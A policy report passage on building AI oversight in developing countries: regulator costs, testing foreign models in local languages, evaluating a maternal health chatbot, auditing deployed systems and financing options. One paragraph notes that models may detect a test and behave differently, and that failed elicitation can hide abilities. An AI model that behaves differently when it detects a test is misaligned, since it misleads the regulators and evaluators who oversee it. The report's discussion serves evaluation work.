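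Eight people could use these powers: a head, two lawyers, two evaluators, a technical auditor and two inspectors. If they earned the Kenyan office's average salary, with double pay for the head and the three technical staff, salaries would come to $192,000 a year. If other costs were three times the salary bill, as they are in Kenya, the total would be about $770,000 a year. This is less than the cost of the computing power for one training run of a modest national model. A unit inside an existing authority could also save on offices and accountants.

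If the team spent half its time on registration, advice and small complaints, it could take about five contested cases a year to a decision and defend two of them on appeal. The two lawyers would run out of time first, so the team should choose cases in which one order protects many people or a ruling will lead other suppliers to change. It should leave regulatory sandboxes for later, because financial regulators have spent between $25,000 and more than $1 million on each one.

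A regulator's independence depends partly on how it receives its money. Kenya's commissioner serves a single six-year term, so there is no temptation to please the government to win a second one. But the office receives its Treasury funds through the government department for digital technology, and reports that late payments have disrupted its work. A regulator that may have to switch off a ministry's chatbot should receive its money directly, in a budget fixed for several years.

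A state as small as Barbados could begin with one lawyer and one inspector in its data protection office, give them the same powers, and hire evaluators by the day when a case needs them.

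## Can a country test a frontier model it did not build?

A country can test how well a foreign model works in its own languages and whether a service built on the model is harming people. It usually can't measure a closed model's dangerous capabilities by itself, because only the developer can provide the necessary access. The tests it can do alone are fairly cheap. Testing the maternal health chatbot in one language might take about 485 hours of work and cost about $6,000.

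### What testers need access to

A dangerous capability is something a model could do that would cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. If the public version of a model refuses to help, the tester learns about its safeguards but not what the model could do without them. To measure the capability, testers need a version with the safeguards switched off, preferably before release. They also need specialists who can try different instructions and tools until the model does as well as it can, a process called capability elicitation. Without elicitation, evaluators can badly misjudge a model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies.

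A country can use ordinary paid access to test whether a model works in local languages and institutions. For example, it can check whether the model's advice follows national treatment guidelines and refers women to real clinics. Determining whether a service harms people requires records of the answers they received and what happened to them afterward, and the foreign developer has few of these records.

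| Question | Access needed | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model do something dangerous? | A version without safeguards, or the weights | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| Does it work in local languages and institutions? | The public interface, plus the local supplier's instructions and documents | The developer and the local supplier |
| Does the service harm people? | Message logs, complaints and health records | The ministry, its supplier and clinics |

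Open-weight models are easier to test. A regulator can rent a server with eight GPUs for about $3,000 a week, run the model privately and repeat the test on the same version. The regulator still needs specialists to test for dangerous capabilities, and few developing countries have them.

For the most capable closed models, a country may also have to ask the US government. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said India was talking to American officials about joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for cyber defence. India wanted to use the programme's model to test its critical systems, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Krishnan said India had already started this work with other models, which could do 60 to 70 per cent of it.

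### How large the language gaps are

The scores below come from *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). Each is an average over seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. The African languages include Kiswahili, Hausa and Wolof.

| Model | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
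| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |

Gemma 3 is the only open-weight model of the three. A ministry that chose it over GPT-4.1 would lose almost nothing in English but more than 14 points in the African languages. If the ministry keeps an open-weight model as a fallback, it should test that model in local languages too.

The gap also depends on the task. GPT-4.1 was almost as good at recognising what a user wanted in the African languages (84.4) as in English (87.8), but in mathematics it scored 59.9 in the African languages and 82.4 in English. A chatbot might therefore recognise a woman's question about her iron tablets and still get the dose wrong.

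On a reading comprehension test, the best of three models scored 77.0 per cent in African languages, 84.7 per cent in South Asian languages and 92.6 per cent in those of western, northern and southern Europe. Voice of India, an Indian speech test, covers 15 languages and includes background noise and speakers who mix languages. The Mainstream (2026) reports that Sarvam's model came first or second in most of these languages, that Google's Gemini models were close behind, and that several other global models made more errors.

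All the models in the table date from early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. A regulator should treat these scores as a reason to test the current version, not as an estimate of its performance. Some scores also seem to result from faults in the test. Llama 4 scored 25.0 per cent in English reading comprehension, about what guessing among four options would give, and only 11.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge. The marking software probably failed to recognise its answers, so testers should read some of the raw answers before trusting a score.

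Many languages have few existing tests to rerun. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) note in *Sunflower* that leading models do well in widely spoken languages such as Swahili and Yoruba but unevenly in smaller ones. Their organisation, Sunbird AI in Uganda, adapted two open models, which then understood most Ugandan languages better than other models did at the time. Creoles can be missing from tests altogether. Nigerian Pidgin, which Azime and colleagues describe as the most widely spoken language in Africa, is not in FLORES-200, the translation set on which several standard tests are based.

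Azime and colleagues rank African languages by how ready they are for safety testing, using the amount of text available, models' scores, the number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has an AI policy. The ranking helps researchers decide where a test is feasible. But a health ministry should test a model in the languages its patients speak, including the lowest-ranked ones, where the model is most likely to fail.

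### Testing the maternal health chatbot

The ministry should begin by deciding which results would stop the launch. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with little money to establish what decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something.

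Native speakers then write 300 cases, about 100 of which should describe emergencies. They use the words women would use in a text message, with misspellings, borrowed English words and indirect ways of describing bleeding. Translating English questions would be quicker but would miss much of this. A published test is unlikely to replace these cases, because many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one such test, and few tests match the setting in which people will use the system, as Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* explains.

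Clinicians follow the national guidelines to list what a good answer to each case must include and what would make an answer dangerous. For example, a woman with a severe headache and blurred vision late in pregnancy may have pre-eclampsia, so any answer that does not recommend urgent care fails, even if the rest is accurate.

The evaluator sends every case through the text-message service, since the supplier's instructions or the limit on message length can spoil a good model's answer. The evaluator sends each case five times because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the chatbot gets a case wrong one time in five, a single attempt has a 20 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and five attempts have a 67 per cent chance.

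Two midwives mark each answer without seeing the other's mark, and a clinician settles their disagreements. They also weight errors by the harm they could do. Suppose a clumsy or incomplete answer counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 100:

Harm score = minor errors + 100 × missed emergencies

Suppose a missed emergency adds 100 points to a chatbot's score and any other error adds 1, so a lower score is better. One chatbot gets 95 per cent of the 1,500 answers right, but 10 of its 75 errors are missed emergencies, so it scores 1,065. Another gets only 90 per cent right, but just one of its 150 errors is a missed emergency, so it scores 249. The second is safer, even though its supplier would advertise a lower accuracy. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the clinicians should set them before anyone sees the results.

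The costs below assume hourly pay of $5 for native speakers, $10 for midwives, $15 for clinicians and $18 for an evaluator. The fee for using the model would be less than $100.

| Work | Who does it | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 300 cases | Native speakers | 100 | $500 |
| Setting the marking rules | Clinicians | 100 | $1,500 |
| Marking 1,500 answers twice | Midwives | 150 | $1,500 |
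| Settling disagreements | Clinicians | 15 | $225 |
| Designing, running and analysing the test | Evaluator | 120 | $2,160 |
| Total | | 485 | $5,885 |

Testing a second language would cost about half as much, because the clinicians can reuse most of their rules. After each model update, the evaluator could rerun just the 100 emergency cases for about $860. The ministry's contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance so that the evaluator knows when to rerun them.

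Another AI model could mark the answers more cheaply, but a model that is weak in a language may also judge answers in it poorly. The international network's guide advises evaluators to check automated marking against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests keeping questions private, since a model trained on them would get an inflated score. But the guide does not cover how to build a new test, which is what a country with an untested language most needs to know.

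Even if the chatbot handles all 100 test emergencies correctly, its true failure rate in such cases could be nearly 3 per cent. If 100 women a day wrote to it with an emergency, it might fail three of them, so the ministry would still have to monitor the service after launch.

### National institutes and joint tests

The network behind the guide, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members. Kenya is the only developing country among them. The others are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

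Kenya took part in a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The participating institutes translated about 700 English prompts into the other nine languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore's institute ran the tests, a third model marked the answers, and people at each institute checked the marks in one to three languages. Safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in English.

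The exercise was mainly meant to improve the methods, and its lessons apply to the chatbot test. Literal translations did not work well, partly because English names in a translated prompt left the model with a mixture of languages. The model that marked the answers was useful for a first pass, but people still had to check its marks, and they sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer. The results come from one run per language on two models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current frontier models.

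Other countries can reuse some of the work. The institutes put their test data on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, so a Tanzanian regulator could start from the Kiswahili prompts without joining the network. It would need to add private questions, because developers can train on public ones. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a later joint exercise that tested AI agents, systems that plan and use tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Kenya took part again, and the languages included Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The chatbot would need similar tests if the ministry let it book appointments or open patient records.

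India is not a member of the network, although the joint tests have included two of its languages. The government's IndiaAI programme has announced an AI Safety Institute that divides its work among cells hosted by universities, companies and public bodies. This suits a country whose engineers are spread across many institutions. But because companies can host cells, the institute will have to keep them out of tests of their own products.

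The institute was not yet fully set up in October 2026. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said it had 13 safety projects and would add more after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

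India has people who can test models. AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena*, a project at IIT Madras with support from Google Cloud, asks the public to compare models on language, local context and safety. Public votes can show which answers people prefer, but are a poor way to find a rare and dangerous mistake in an answer that reads well. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the Indian testing company AiEnsured, argues in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that tests of foreign models should also cover accents, gender, caste, religion and income. His company would gain from such a rule, but these tests could catch a chatbot that gives worse advice to women from one caste despite a good average score.

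### Services already in use

Most of this testing takes place before launch or in a laboratory. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms.

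Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new AI safety institutes will not close this gap. Governments designed the institutes to study frontier models and risks such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Their mandates do not include monitoring AI systems used in welfare or health care after launch, or measuring the effects on the people those systems serve. Rich countries have other bodies that do some of this work, but many developing countries have none. The institutes are also small, with average budgets of about $10 million and a few dozen staff each. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the gap more on a lack of funding than on a lack of skill, since nobody has to commission an audit or pay for one.

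Their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits and would benefit if funders required them. Their count is still credible, because they name the cases and explain what they left out. The argument about mandates fits India less well, because on paper its institute is responsible for protecting citizens from any harm from the use of AI, which would include harm from a faulty welfare system.

An unpublished Eticas audit shows what a laboratory test can miss. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for risk, and its developers reported 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect. That measures how well the model ranks all children, nearly all of whom were never in danger. The model was actually predicting which children the authorities would separate from their families, which happened to about 3 in 1,000. At the risk score that triggered an alert, it missed 27 per cent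 of the children who were separated.

The audit's figures also imply many false alarms. Among 100,000 children, the authorities would separate about 300 from their families. If the system flags the 5 per cent with the highest scores, it flags 5,000 children, including 219 of the 300. More than 95 per cent of the alerts would concern children whom the authorities would not separate. That may be acceptable if an alert leads to an offer of help, but much less so if it leads to an investigation.

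Auditors can find such problems without seeing a model's code. In Brazil, Eticas examined Robot Laura, a system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Eticas compared the system's predictions with what happened to 2,874 patients. Among those aged 18 to 39, the system's alerts were correct for 68 per cent of the men but only 39 per cent of the women. It also missed a disproportionate number of the young women who were in danger.

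But auditors need the records. Officials in the Indian state of Telangana denied Amnesty International access to a system that matches people's records across government databases, and Amnesty could not complete its audit. The ministry's contract for the chatbot should therefore give outsiders access to the logs. Midwives could then read 400 conversations a month, with names removed, in about 20 hours for $200. They could choose half at random to estimate the overall error rate, and half from conversations containing words that suggest an emergency.

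The ministry can't tell from logs whether a woman would have gone to a clinic sooner without the chatbot. To find out, it could introduce the chatbot in randomly chosen districts first and compare their health records with those of districts still waiting for it.

### Relying on another country's tests

Medicines regulators faced a similar problem long before AI. A small country can't repeat a manufacturer's clinical trials, so its regulator may give weight to an assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO) or a trusted foreign authority. Under one WHO procedure, national regulators can read the WHO's assessment and inspection reports in confidence if the manufacturer agrees. The regulators then aim to decide within 90 days. Each one checks that the product is the same one the WHO assessed, considers local conditions such as storage in hot weather, and remains responsible for its own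 decision. Some neighbouring states also review medicines jointly.

A country could divide the work on AI in the same way. It could accept a trusted institute's tests of dangerous capabilities and do the language tests and monitoring itself. Its own institute, with the average budget that Galdon Clavell and Magaard report, would cost about 13 times as much as the eight-person regulator that could handle a few contested cases a year. Few developing countries could justify that expense, especially since they would still need the developer's permission to test its closed models.

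Relying on a foreign assessment is harder for AI than for medicines. A tablet's ingredients stay the same after approval, but a developer can change a model, its safeguards or its hidden instructions several times a year, sometimes under the same product name. The assessment should identify the exact version tested, and a country relying on it should treat it as out of date after a major change. The assessment also does not cover a version that the local supplier has fine-tuned.

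A country that relies on others' tests may also see only part of the evidence. According to the UK institute, Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible, but would let evaluators withhold sensitive details about biological or cyber tests and about ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Withholding these details is sensible in a public report, but a regulator that sees only that version can't tell whether the testers considered the risks that matter to it. Governments could share fuller reports in confidence, as they do for medicines, though they may need the developer's consent.

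Unlike medicines, models can also behave differently when they detect a test. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the regulator has good evidence that it has that ability. If it fails, or behaves perfectly, the evidence is weaker, because the testers may have elicited its abilities poorly or the model may have detected the test. A country that relies on foreign test reports should therefore give more weight to a report that finds a danger than to one that finds none. In its own tests, it can use cases that closely resemble real patients' messages and compare the chatbot's answers with those it gives to real patients.

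## Who could pay for computing power, training and regulators together?

No single source is likely to pay for all three. Lenders and companies will pay for data centres that can earn money, and donors and employers will pay for some training. Regulators earn very little, so taxpayers will have to cover most of their costs. In late November 2026, a Global Fund for AI, which would focus on the least prepared countries, was still a proposal.

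### Why data centres attract the money

A data centre can earn money to repay a loan by renting out its GPUs. A GPU rented 80 per cent of the time at $2.20 an hour brings in about $15,400 a year and costs about $5,000 a year to run. The remaining $10,400 would cover the yearly payments on a five-year loan at 5 per cent for a $35,000 GPU in an existing building, but not for a $60,000 GPU. A lender can check these numbers in advance, and can take and resell the machines if the borrower stops paying.

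Training pays for itself only when the graduate takes a well-paid job. An engineer with a $90,000 remote job could repay the cost of a $20,000 fellowship, but an evaluator on an Indian government salary could not. Funding training with student loans therefore gives graduates a reason to avoid public jobs, unless the government cancels part of the debt for each year they work for a regulator.

A regulator that stops a dangerous chatbot may save patients' lives, but those patients don't know it and don't pay for it. Fines bring in little, as the accounts of Kenya's data protection office show. A regulator also needs money every year, because its rules go unenforced if its staff leave when a grant ends.

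Recent announcements fit this pattern. Velasco and colleagues' *Financing the AI Triad* lists Microsoft investments of $1.7 billion in Indonesia, $1.3 billion in Mexico and $300 million in South Africa. Google committed $37 million to AI across Africa, and Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced $7.5 million for a centre that will expand the use of AI in health care, farming and schools. Some of this difference is unavoidable because data centres cost more than courses. But Microsoft also expects to earn back its investment from customers in Indonesia, while no investor can expect a return from funding a regulator.

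### The UN's minimum for every country

In 2024, UN members asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* called for "voluntary" options, which ruled out a global tax, and stressed private and philanthropic money. Guterres replied in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorted countries into five tiers and matched each tier with the money it could realistically attract.

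| Tier | What the country has | Most realistic money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Few experts, unreliable power and internet, no workable strategy | Taxes, aid, philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, first pilots, fragmented rules | Taxes, aid, philanthropy |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or cluster, some start-ups | Philanthropy, development loans and private partners together |
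| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI, advanced cloud access, a skilled workforce | The same mix, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own large models and frontier research | Private investment and loans |

Guterres argues that private investors mostly stay away from countries in the lowest two tiers because the likely return is too low for the risk. He advises these countries to start with a little local computing power and rent the rest.

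To leave tier 0, a country needs what he calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity. It consists of skills, compute, data, reusable models, a national strategy and cooperation with other countries, supported by basic policy. He expects this minimum to be about the same size everywhere, which puts small states at a disadvantage. Barbados would need nearly as much as a country a hundred times larger.

The minimum only partly covers regulators. Guterres wants officials to know enough to write effective laws, but he does not list an office with the staff and powers to enforce them. A country could reach tier 1 with a strategy, some GPUs and a few hundred trained officials, but without anyone who has the power to order a ministry to switch off a chatbot.

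His proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and take a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided its money equally among them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million. This is only an illustration, since the list is a poor guide to need. It includes Singapore, a small island state with its own AI safety institute, and leaves out Kenya and Nigeria.

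Even $11 million could pay for all three needs for four years if the country rented its computing power. The budget below uses Kenyan public pay and prices from earlier sections.

| Item | Basis | Four-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Eight staff, $770,000 a year | $3.1 million |
| Compute | 200,000 rented GPU-hours a year at $2.20 | $1.8 million |
| Training | 100 fellowships at $20,000 | $2.0 million |
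| Data, language tests and administration | What remains | $4.0 million |

If the country bought a cluster of 100 GPUs instead, it would spend about $6 million on the machines and $2 million on running them. The remaining $2.9 million would not quite pay for the regulator, leaving nothing for training or data.

### Ways to raise the money and hand it out

The simplest method is a pooled grant. Governments, foundations and companies pay into one fund, and a committee of donors, UN agencies and recipients runs it. Independent experts assess each country's proposal. A ministry then writes one application instead of one for each donor. Grants don't have to be repaid, so they suit regulators. But Guterres suggests the fund could close once it has met its goals, and a regulator would still have to pay salaries.

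A fund can also hold back part of each grant until the country meets a target. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or roughly $2.8 billion a year. The AI fund would have, at most, slightly more than that yearly amount for its whole first phase.

Good targets are harder to find for AI than for health, where a fund can count the people who receive treatment. For a related scheme, Guterres suggests targets such as setting up a minimum of computing power, training a certain number of AI professionals or writing a national strategy. A government could do all three without testing any chatbots. He also credits a German course for policymakers because more than 87 per cent of its graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. Governments that were already working on a strategy were probably the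 most likely to send people, so the figure is weak evidence of what the course achieved.

A better target for a regulator would be the share of its demands for information that companies answered on time, as verified by an outside auditor. A fund should not pay a regulator according to how many fines it issues, because the regulator would then profit from punishing companies.

Bonds let a fund spend promised money before donors pay it. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, raises money this way. Donor governments sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi spends the proceeds immediately. The donors' later payments go to the bondholders. According to Guterres, the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years.

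The interest comes out of the donors' money, however. If donors pledged $100 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4 per cent interest, the bonds would raise about $811 million of the $1 billion, before fees. The interest is worth paying for vaccines, because earlier funding protects children sooner. Bonds are a poor way to buy GPUs, because donors would still be paying for the chips in the tenth year, long after most had become obsolete. Regulators need a steady income more than a large sum at the start. Bonds might work better for collections of speech and text, which stay useful for longer.

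Guterres also proposes debt relief in exchange for spending on AI. Suppose a country owes a creditor $2 million a year for five years. If the creditor cancels the debt and the country spends that money on AI at home instead, its total spending stays the same, so it has no extra money for hospitals. If it could not have repaid the whole debt anyway, the deal might cost it more than defaulting. The main benefit is that the country saves foreign currency, since it needed dollars to repay its creditor but can pay evaluators and lawyers in its own currency. Debt relief is therefore better suited to funding salaries than imported chips, which the country would still have to buy with foreign currency.

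The most unusual proposal, from Guterres, is for large technology companies to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". The sum this would raise depends on which transactions count, and he does not define them.

Value of transactions needed = money to raise / contribution rate

| Money to raise | At 0.01% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
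| $3 billion | $30 trillion | $6 trillion |

The largest American cloud and AI companies expect to spend $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. A contribution of 0.05 per cent of that spending would raise only about $375 million.

Guterres cites the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency, as a precedent. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, raising $1 billion would take over seven years. France and other countries with the charge also legally require passengers to pay it. A technology company could leave a voluntary scheme after one bad quarter, and its competitors would save money by never joining.

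### Promises and payments by December 2026

After publishing his options, Guterres told UN members he would soon begin consultations on setting up the fund, according to the United Nations. In New Delhi in February 2026, he announced a target of $3 billion. He called this less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true only of a company with annual revenue above $300 billion. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

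The fund was still only a proposal on 23 November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it. The November summit in Bridgetown also called for more investment in AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but that call does not commit anyone to pay.

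American politics may make fundraising harder, since the companies with the most to give are American. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. He was not talking about the fund, but his government might see a UN fund that also paid for regulators as a step toward global governance.

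Countries have been more willing to offer help in kind than money. By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, according to Global Issues. Nominating a centre is a much smaller commitment than giving money, since a government can choose a university it already funds.

The largest fund planned for Africa is worth $60 billion, and leaders agreed to set it up at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Divided equally among Africa's 54 countries, it would give each about $1.1 billion, a hundred times the smaller share of the UN fund. Three months later, Guterres cautioned that the source of the money was unclear in several recent announcements of AI funding. Governments should not plan their budgets around the $60 billion until the organisers publish signed contributions. Even if fully funded, the African fund would leave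 out the 48 of the 92 vulnerable countries that are in other regions.

The African Development Bank and UNDP have a separate programme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. They began implementing it in October 2026, starting with five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). They aim to "mobilise" money, a term development banks often use to include private investment alongside their own. The total could therefore consist mostly of spending on data centres that companies would have built anyway. The programme's accounts would be more useful if they separated grants, loans and private investment, and showed how much of each the five countries had received and how much went to regulators.

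World Bank money for AI can be hard to identify because it may be part of a broader digital project. According to Velasco and colleagues, Rwanda borrowed on easy terms through the Bank's Digital Acceleration Project, which the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank co-financed, to pay for data centres and shared government platforms. Those platforms can support AI, but they also run ordinary services, so counting the whole loan as AI spending would be an exaggeration.

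Current AI is one of the better-funded efforts. Governments, foundations and companies launched it in Paris in 2025 with an initial $400 million for public datasets, open-source software and infrastructure. The money could indirectly help the regulator of the maternal health chatbot by paying for speech and text data in the languages the chatbot's patients use.

### Matching the money to the stage

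Velasco and colleagues divide AI capacity into data, algorithms and compute in *Financing the AI Triad*, which the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published in February 2026. They argue that each component goes through three stages that need different kinds of funding.

A collection of recorded speech in a local language, for example, will have no buyers at first. A grant or a long government loan has to pay for the recordings, because a commercial loan would fall due before there were any customers. Once the collection exists, a funder can pay for measurable improvements, such as fewer transcription errors. When hospitals and phone companies use it every day, private investors may pay to expand it. A grant at that point could waste public money on a business that could borrow instead.

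The paper also draws lessons from nine international funds, including Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the Green Climate Fund. It recommends that no contributor hold more than 20 per cent of the votes, that donors renew their funding every three to five years, and that a fund keep a year of payments in reserve. The limit on votes stops one donor from controlling decisions, but a fund would still lose 40 per cent of its income if a donor supplying that share withdrew.

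Velasco and colleagues describe the framework as untested. They found no published research that systematically compares ways of financing AI capacity in low-income countries, so the lessons from health and climate are informed guesses. The framework is a reasonable way to plan a dataset or a data centre, but its financing plan leaves out people and regulators, although Velasco and colleagues call both essential.

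Its timetable would not suit a regulator either. A country would usually get its first funding for 12 months, and more if it could show results. A junior engineer needs about three years before training others, and few good lawyers will leave a secure job for a one-year post. A funder that wants a working regulator should commit to at least five years of funding, with the government's share of the cost rising each year.

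### Hospitals, debt and free credits

The strongest case against spending on AI is that poor countries have more urgent needs. The $6 million that buys a cluster of 100 GPUs could instead give 1.2 million pupils eight months of lessons from Rori, the text-message mathematics tutor, if it still cost about $5 per pupil at that scale. Velasco and colleagues accept that large AI investments could take money from health, education and basic infrastructure, where returns may be more predictable. They also mention that countries can gain by waiting while prices fall.

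This argument is much stronger against buying hardware than against paying for oversight. A ministry can delay buying GPUs with little harm, but it can't delay checking a chatbot's advice once patients are using the chatbot. The $6,000 test of the chatbot in one language is also cheap compared with almost any health programme. Velasco and colleagues also see a danger in investing too little, because countries that fall behind may have to keep buying systems that suit them badly.

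Loans create their own risks. Development banks often lend for 20 years or more, while a GPU may be worth running for three to five, so a government could still be repaying the loan for its first machines when it buys the fourth set. Many of these loans are in dollars. If the local currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, repayments rise by half in local money, and the government could easily cut the regulator's budget to cover them.

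Donors also bring their own priorities. Guterres warns of funds that duplicate one another and of many small pilots that nobody expands. A donor-funded pilot may also hire engineers the regulator wants by paying them more. A regulator that depends on one foreign government for money could find it awkward to investigate that country's companies. Grants from several donors reduce this problem, as does a published agreement that no donor has a say in which cases the regulator takes.

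Guterres suggests that companies could provide computing credits or training cheaply, without making a profit, and gain new customers and recruits in return. Free cloud credits can be valuable to a start-up or a university. But suppose a company gives the health ministry $308,000 in credits, enough to run a dedicated server with eight GPUs for two years. In the third year the ministry gets a bill for $154,000, and by then it may find it hard to switch providers. The ministry should accept such an offer only if it knows the later price and can take its data elsewhere, and it should budget for the third year before the first begins. A regulator should refuse credits from any company it may have to investigate.

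### Money a country can raise itself

Registration fees are the most obvious source of money for a regulator. In Kenya they raised 57.2 million shillings for the data protection office in 2024/25, about 7 per cent of its budget. To fund an eight-person AI regulator in the same way, each of the 6,965 organisations that registered that year would have to pay about $110 more. If the regulator charged only the suppliers of AI systems in sensitive areas, and there were 200 of them, each would have to pay $3,850. A foreign cloud company could easily afford that, but a local start-up might leave the market, so the fee should depend on the company's size.

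Fees can influence a regulator too. A regulator that depends on them loses money whenever it turns a company away. It could avoid this by charging for each application, whatever the decision, and by passing any surplus to the treasury.

Many countries also have a universal service fund, which collects a small share of telephone and internet companies' revenue and uses it to connect places that are unprofitable to serve. In a market with $1 billion of annual revenue, a 1 per cent levy raises $10 million a year, and 8 per cent of that would pay for the regulator. Parliament might have to change the law first, since these funds usually exist to extend networks. There is also a good argument for keeping the money for networks in low-income countries, where most people are still offline, because a village's first reliable connection may do more for AI use than anything in an AI strategy.

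A third possibility is to fund regulators through a charge on computing power. A charge of 10 cents per GPU-hour would add less than 5 per cent to a price of $2.20. If Cassava built all 12,000 of its planned GPUs and kept them in use 80 per cent of the time, the charge would raise $8.4 million a year, enough to fund ten regulators with eight staff each. A national cluster of 100 GPUs would raise only $70,000, so the idea works only where the industry is already large. Customers could also avoid the charge by renting abroad.

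Smaller countries could use a low-interest loan for computing power to fund a regulator as well. A government that borrows $12 million over five years for 200 GPUs saves about $800,000 a year if it pays 5 per cent interest instead of 15, slightly more than the regulator costs. A development bank could offer the lower rate on condition that the government spends the saving on oversight. The saving ends when the loan does, so the government would need to move the regulator gradually into its ordinary budget.

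Most countries can afford that. In Rwanda, which has about 14 million people, a regulator of this size would cost each person between five and six cents a year. In Barbados it would cost each person more than $2.50, so small states have a good reason to seek to share the cost with neighbours.

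## What can countries in a region share?

Neighbouring countries can share computing power, language data, tests and legal drafting, which usually saves small countries money. Each country has more reason to keep its own power to issue orders. In telecoms and medicines, successful regional bodies do the expert work and send a recommendation to national authorities, which decide. By December 2026, regional AI bodies in Africa and Southeast Asia had produced strategies, guides and working groups, but none of these bodies could compel a company or a ministry to act.

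### Five things to share

Sharing GPUs saves money by keeping them busy. Two countries that would each use 100 GPUs for 40 per cent of the time could share one cluster of 100 that is in use 80 per cent of the time. If each GPU costs $60,000 and is bought with a loan at 5 per cent interest, sharing cuts the cost of each hour of GPU use from $5.38 to $2.69. However, the countries can no longer start jobs whenever they like, and the one without the machines depends on the other's power supply, customs service and courts.

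Language data is easier to share because copies cost almost nothing. The 20,000 questions and answers for fine-tuning the maternal health chatbot would cost about $16,700 in one language. For a Kiswahili set, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could each pay less than $5,600, plus the cost of checking for local differences in how women describe their symptoms. But nobody can take back a copy once it is shared, so the partners should first agree whether companies may train on the data and confirm whether the speakers consented to that.

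Countries that share a test laboratory need fewer evaluators, who are among the hardest staff to find. But each country loses control over when its systems are tested. If the laboratory spends a month on one country's credit-scoring system, another country's chatbot has to wait. The countries also need a rule on publishing results, because a bad result may embarrass a member's ministry.

Countries that share legal rules save drafting time, and a supplier is more likely to comply in a small market if the same rules apply in neighbouring countries. But each country gives up some freedom to change the rules. The *Electronic Communications Bill* from ECTEL, the Eastern Caribbean's telecoms authority, would replace its members' separate telecommunications acts with a common text. A member that later wanted a different rule would have to persuade the others or abandon the common text.

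A regulator with authority over several states would save its members the most, but they would also give up the most control. One team could investigate the chatbot's supplier on behalf of every member, and a supplier that ignored the team would risk losing its business across the region. But officials from other countries could order a national health ministry to switch off a service, and its patients could not vote those officials' governments out.

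### When sharing pays

Suppose a testing office costs a fixed amount F each year, however many countries use it. A country that builds its own office pays F. In a group of n countries, each pays an equal share plus its own coordination cost, c, which covers travel, negotiation, paperwork and delay:

Cost per country in a group = F/n + c

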